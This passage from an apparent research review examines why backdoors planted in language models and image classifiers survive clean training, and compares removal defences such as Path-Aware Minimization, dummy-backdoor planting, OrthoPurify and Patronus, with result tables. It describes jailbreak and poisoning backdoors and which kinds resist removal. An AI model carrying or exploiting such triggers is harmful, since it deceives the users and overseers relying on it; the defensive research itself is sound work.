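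Its assumptions are also far from real training. The three datasets must be statistically independent, and their probabilities must follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main theoretical limitation. The model compresses all three datasets together, so their order has no effect. In real training, the model sees them one after another, with different learning rates, and a small dataset seen last can have influence far out of proportion to its size. Only the assumption that there is much more pretraining data than alignment data clearly holds.

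The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive examples had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the theory to attribute this pattern to a greater restoring force, since deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state.

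But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, and a model that has moved further in one direction has a larger error to correct when the target is reversed. That alone could make the initial fall faster, without any pull from pretraining. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained on negative text first, which is equally consistent with this simpler explanation and with the spring analogy.

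Another test compared training an earlier version of a model on a later version's outputs (forward) with training the later version on the earlier version's outputs (backward). The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). However, the two losses come from different texts, and one text can have a lower loss just because it is more predictable.

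*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits each change into two influences that these experiments mix together. The driving force depends on the new training data, and the rebound force depends on how narrow the model's current distribution of answers is. In the paper's experiments, reverse fine-tuning quickly returned models to their baseline however long the original fine-tuning had lasted. Models may therefore tend to revert even if dataset size isn't the reason.

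None of this work involved backdoors, and the elasticity argument gives no clear prediction for them. If poison counts as part of the pretraining data, it should share the stiffness of the whole corpus. But the theorem deals with the average fit to that corpus, and a model could forget a few hundred documents without visibly changing the average. If poison counts as a separate dataset, it should be the softest spring, since Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, for instance, hold far less text than a realistic SFT set. A backdoor from pretraining should then be among the first things that post-training erases, but Hu and colleagues' results with agents show that it need not be.

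## What attempts at removal show about the cause

If clean training fails to remove a backdoor for a particular reason, a method that addresses that reason should succeed, so trying a defence also tests an explanation of why the backdoor survives. For example, if purification leaves the weights too close to where they started, moving them further should stop the backdoor from coming back. If different backdoors share parts of the model, a defender could get rid of an unknown one by planting a known one and then removing that. Most researchers who tried these ideas wanted a working defence, so they often left out the controls needed to tell one cause from another.

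### Pushing the weights further away

Min and colleagues tested their own explanation in this way. They had found that the weights of purified image classifiers stay near the backdoored weights along the line between the two, so they designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to move them further along it. The defender doesn't need the real trigger, because BTI-DBF supplies a reconstruction of it. PAM starts with the current weights W equal to the backdoored weights W₀, then repeats four steps:

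1. Take a batch of correctly labelled pictures, some clean and some with the reconstructed trigger.
2. Find the direction back to the backdoored model, d = W₀ − W.
3. Move a distance ρ in that direction to get a temporary model, W′ = W + ρ·d/‖d‖.
4. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at W′, and use it to update the current model: W becomes W − η·g, where η is the learning rate.

In the first round W and W₀ are identical, so d has no direction and an implementation has to make an exception.

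The toy model with two numbers shows why the temporary model helps. Training on a triggered example with the correct answer changes the weights in proportion to p, the probability that the trigger still works. Once purification has brought p down to 2%, the updates are small and training nearly stops. If the temporary model still responds to the trigger half the time, the updates are 25 times as large, and the weights keep changing.

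The table shows averages over the attacks that Min and colleagues tried, with 5% of the original training pictures poisoned. The last two columns give the attack success rate (ASR) after the relearning test.

| Pictures and network | Accuracy before PAM | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | PAM, then retraining | Exact purification, then retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% | 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
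| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% | 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% | 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% | 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% | 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

PAM is best compared with BTI-DBF, which also trains on reconstructed triggers but uses ordinary updates. In the first of these settings, retraining after BTI-DBF brought the four backdoors' success rates back to between 68.6% and 100%. After PAM, the highest rate was 8.31%. Training on reconstructed triggers was therefore not enough by itself, and PAM's extra step probably accounts for the difference, as Min and colleagues' explanation predicts. This result doesn't show that PAM removed the backdoors completely, because PAM, like exact purification, may also have taught the model a response that retraining must first undo.

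On CIFAR-10, PAM lowered accuracy by just under 2 percentage points, compared with between 1 and 1.7 for exact purification. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, compared with about 2.4. The backdoor with a different pattern in each picture also partly returned, to about 14%, in ResNet-50 and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a different ρ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. This may not matter much, because they found that the results changed little once ρ was above 0.3.

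A more basic limit is that PAM depends on the reconstructed trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers poorly for some attacks, including ones where the backdoor is entangled with features the model uses on clean pictures. They treat the model's history as three tasks learned in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Earlier research on continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, found that learning a new task damages performance on an old one more when the two are alike. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning must resemble the backdoor task and be as unrelated as possible to the clean task.

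Clean fine-tuning does the opposite, since it resembles the clean task and may have little in common with the backdoor. The account also fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who trained agents on two backdoors in succession. The first backdoor never survived intact if the second had the same type of trigger. Zhu and colleagues used this condition to build a method called BI-BAU, which searches for changes to a picture that resemble the backdoor's features but leave the picture's main content alone. They report that the attack success rate stays low even when an attacker tries to reactivate the backdoor.

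### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Perhaps training can remove an unknown backdoor if it resembles something the backdoor relies on, even if it doesn't resemble the backdoor itself. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already had a jailbreak backdoor and planted another one, with a trigger they chose. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests that contained the new trigger. Each step used 200 examples with the new trigger and none with the original.

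The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ASR is the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. The number in brackets is GPT-4o's average rating, out of 10, of the model's helpfulness on ordinary requests.

| Original trigger | No defence | Training on refusals without a trigger | BEEAR | Planting and removing a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
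| Random string | 83.8% (5.30) | 57.6% (5.40) | 8.1% (1.59) | 1.0% (5.44) |
| Writing style | 92.9% (5.21) | 87.9% (5.44) | 58.6% (4.74) | 7.1% (5.42) |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% (5.04) | 24.2% (5.32) | 16.2% (4.56) | 2.0% (5.19) |

Of the methods compared, training on refusals without a trigger is the closest to ordinary safety training. It left much of the backdoor working, especially when the trigger was a writing style. Planting and removing a backdoor worked far better. It also brought the attack success rate to about 3% or less in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, although Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

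BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. BEEAR searches for changes that produce unsafe output and trains the model to behave safely despite them. If triggers shift the activations in some common way, the defender could train against that shift without finding the trigger. The results only partly support this idea. BEEAR did much better than plain refusals against the random-string trigger, but it ruined the model's helpfulness, and a model that refused almost everything would produce similar figures. Against the writing-style trigger, it left the backdoor working more than half the time.

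Iwahana and colleagues attribute their method's success to mechanisms that different triggers share. They measured the average change each trigger made to the activations in every layer, then compared the changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. It varied more in the early layers.

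High similarity in the later layers is limited evidence that the model detects the two triggers in related ways. Both triggers lead to a harmful answer, so the activations just before the answer should be similar even if the model detects them in unrelated ways. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may contribute to the similarity. Still, the pattern matches that of the *Gaperon* triggers, which also seem to share more of the network near the output than in the early layers.

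The removal stage might also work without any shared backdoor mechanism. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests that have something odd attached, and this refusal could carry over to other odd attachments. A simple control would be to train on the removal data without first planting the researchers' backdoor. Some of the original backdoors may have responded to more than their own triggers from the start. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, the researchers' trigger worked on 33% of requests before they had planted their backdoor.

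When researchers planted a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, removing it didn't reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. The defender therefore has to guess what the hidden behaviour is, though not what triggers it.

### When only the planted backdoor disappears

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) report a much clearer failure. They studied retrievers, models that choose which documents a search agent reads. A trigger in the user's question made the retriever return unhelpful documents, and the agent's answers got worse. They tried several ways to remove the backdoor, including a method adapted from image classification that plants a backdoor and then unlearns it.

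The planted backdoor worked on 100% of 512 training pairs after planting and 0% after unlearning, so a defender who checked only that backdoor would have concluded that the defence had worked. But the original backdoor remained. Xu and colleagues measured its effect with an F1 score, which compares the words in each of the agent's answers with those in the correct one. Before the defence, the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, was 57.0 without the trigger and 28.1 with it. After five passes of planting and five of unlearning, the scores were 56.0 and 26.0. Clean fine-tuning and pruning didn't help either.

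This counts against the idea that all backdoors share one mechanism, because unlearning would then have damaged both backdoors. It doesn't rule out partial overlap. Xu and colleagues note that the method was designed for supervised image tasks and leave adapting it properly to retrievers for future work. A retriever also scores documents rather than writing text, so its backdoors may be organized differently from those in a chat model.

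Bouger and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much backdoors overlap. They removed one backdoor at a time from models that contained several. There were two backdoors of each kind: switching language, changing tone, changing letter case, and producing a fixed sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost untouched. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

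The *Gaperon* results are the most relevant here because the French and German backdoors in those models came from pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either one removed the other. Removing a backdoor that the researchers had added later, which made the model write in lowercase, also weakened both. Training on text without triggers had no such effect. So training can weaken or remove a pretraining backdoor without including its trigger, as long as it includes another trigger that the model has learned to respond to.

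However, all of these triggers consisted of three uncommon words, and Bouger and colleagues point out that the model may simply have learned to ignore sequences of that form. Their backdoors had similar triggers and different effects, whereas those of Iwahana and colleagues had different kinds of trigger and the same effect. Removal spread from one backdoor to another in both experiments, so either similar triggers or a shared effect may be enough. The backdoors that were hard to remove, in the retrievers and among the fixed-sentence backdoors, often tied a trigger to one particular document or sentence. Backdoors of this kind may have less in common with other backdoors, but nobody has tested this directly.

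Whether unlearning a known backdoor removes an unknown one depends partly on which steps they share. If two jailbreak backdoors share only the final step that prevents a refusal, unlearning the known one could block that step for both but leave the unknown one's trigger detector intact. The unknown backdoor would then be only suppressed, and might come back after a little retraining.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) also plant known backdoors, and they claim a more general effect. They report that known and unknown backdoors cluster together in the model's internal representations after the planting. Their method, Locphylax, uses this clustering to lower the average ASR to 4.41%, with accuracy and usefulness within 0.5% of the original model. They say it works on different types of backdoor without knowledge of the trigger. Given the retriever results, it would be risky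 to rely on this clustering in a new kind of model without checking for it first.

### Deleting directions from the weights

Yang and colleagues used a method called OrthoPurify, on models that answer questions about pictures, to test whether a backdoor sits in a few directions of the weight changes from fine-tuning. To find those directions, they compared the suspect model's weight changes with clean ones, which they got by fine-tuning the original pretrained weights for only eight steps on 64 clean examples. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a change in the weights, to both sets of changes.

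Most of the main directions in the two updates lie within 30 degrees of each other. In LLaVA, each of the six attacks also produced a direction more than 70 degrees away from the clean ones. OrthoPurify deletes everything above 50 degrees. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix W, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the purified matrix is

W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

The method reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 main tests, which combined LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with two tasks and six attacks. The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. The largest drop in the question-answering tests was from 70.2 to 61.4 points, and some scores improved. The method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, so it isn't limited to backdoors in the adapter.

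Clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) above 83% for five of the six attacks in LLaVA's captioning tests. It removed one backdoor from the Qwen3-VL question-answering model, cutting the ASR from 97.5% to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Enough clean training can evidently remove a backdoor if it also destroys much of what the model knows.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the suspicious directions, and the ASR was low. The directions were therefore necessary for the backdoor but mostly not sufficient, because the backdoor also needed changes that fine-tuning had made for the ordinary task. This is direct evidence of the kind of sharing that the *Gaperon* studies could only infer from overlapping attention heads.

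OrthoPurify, like comparing activations with a clean copy, can work against a backdoor learned in pretraining only if the defender has a version of the model from before it was poisoned.

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* tries to remove backdoors without a clean reference model. Its preliminary tests indicate that language models store backdoor associations redundantly, which would explain why deleting a few components so often fails. Redundant storage is also compatible with OrthoPurify's results, since that method deletes directions from every weight matrix in the part of the model it treats.

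### Reconstructing triggers in pretrained encoders

A defender without the real trigger or a clean model can still try to reconstruct the trigger. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for pretrained text encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other developers use for classification. In the attacks they studied, the attacker controls the encoder's training and makes each trigger produce a fixed list of numbers, whatever the rest of the text contains. The backdoor can then affect any task a later developer chooses.

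Patronus searches for words that pull many different texts towards the same output. It then retrains the encoder to give a text with a suspected trigger the same output as that text without it, and to give clean texts the same output as before. The table shows one attack on BERT, with all figures measured after the developer's own clean fine-tuning. The accuracies are for the backdoored encoder without and with Patronus.

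| Task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, no defence | ASR, purified encoder | Accuracy, without and with Patronus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 8.0% | 99.6% | 9.0% | 91.9%, 91.7% |
| Offensive language | 30.9% | 100% | 45.6% | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| Spam in email | 0.4% | 35.4% | 1.4% | 98.8%, 98.4% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 91.4% | 3.5% | 93.7%, 94.2% |

The backdoor usually survived fine-tuning on clean data but usually stopped working when the training included the trigger. The main exception was offensive language, where the attack success rate stayed well above the clean encoder's ordinary error rate.

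Patronus doesn't find every trigger. When triggers were whole words that the encoder splits into pieces, its most thorough search found between 77% and 86% of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is enough because the triggers lead to a common region of the encoder's outputs, and correcting some of them also stops the rest from reaching that region. This is another claim about shared mechanisms, and a stricter test of it would measure the attack success rate only for the triggers the search missed.

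These encoders are also easier to search for triggers than a chatbot trained on poisoned web text, because the attacker's control over training gives each trigger the large and very regular effect that the search looks for. In large language models, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that were meanings, such as a certain year, rather than fixed strings. They assumed the defender already knew the hidden behaviour. They learned steering vectors, which are additions to the model's activations, that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for known features that resembled those vectors. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A steering vector that produces the behaviour may act only on the later part of the pathway from trigger to behaviour, and so contain little information about the trigger.

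### Using the model as its own teacher

The retraining stage of Patronus is close to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *TMT* (2026) proposes a version for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and the student starts as another copy. If x is an ordinary observation and x′ is the matching observation with the trigger, training minimizes

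‖student(x) − teacher(x)‖² + ‖student(x′) − teacher(x)‖².

The first term preserves ordinary behaviour. The second trains the student to act as if the trigger weren't there, using the teacher's action as the correct answer. This amounts to exact purification without human labels, so the defender still needs observations that contain the trigger or a good imitation of it.

Distillation into a freshly initialized student would test whether a backdoor persists because of inherited weights. Unlike the student in *TMT*, which inherits every backdoored weight, this one would inherit none. If inherited weights are the cause, and the teacher's examples never include the trigger, the new student should have no backdoor to relearn. This method would probably take far more compute than fine-tuning, because the student would have to learn everything from scratch. It also might not be completely safe.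 In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers that contained no German, but it was a copy of the model that wrote the lists. A relearning test on the new student would help show whether a backdoor can pass this way to a network that isn't a copy.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much the defender has to know and in whether their main published results include a relearning test.

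| Method | What the defender needs | Models | Relearning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact purification | The real trigger | Image classifiers | Yes |
| Path-Aware Minimization | Clean data, from which it reconstructs the trigger | Image classifiers | Yes |
| BI-BAU | A small clean dataset | Mainly image classifiers | Yes |
| OrthoPurify | The weights from before the poisoning and a few clean examples | Models that take pictures and text | Yes, but without a model that never had the backdoor |
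| Patronus | Clean text, from which it reconstructs the triggers | Text encoders | No |
| BEEAR, as Iwahana and colleagues tested it | Examples of safe and unsafe answers | Chat models | No |
| Planting and removing a jailbreak backdoor | The type of hidden behaviour, with examples | Chat models | No |
| Removing one of several backdoors, as Bouger and colleagues did | Ordinary text and one known trigger | Pretrained language models | No |

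All the relearning tests are on vision models. For a language model with a backdoor from pretraining, the most promising methods reconstruct a trigger or remove a planted one, because neither requires a clean earlier version of the model. The *Gaperon* models are suitable for a relearning test because their French backdoor stopped working when the researchers removed only the German one.
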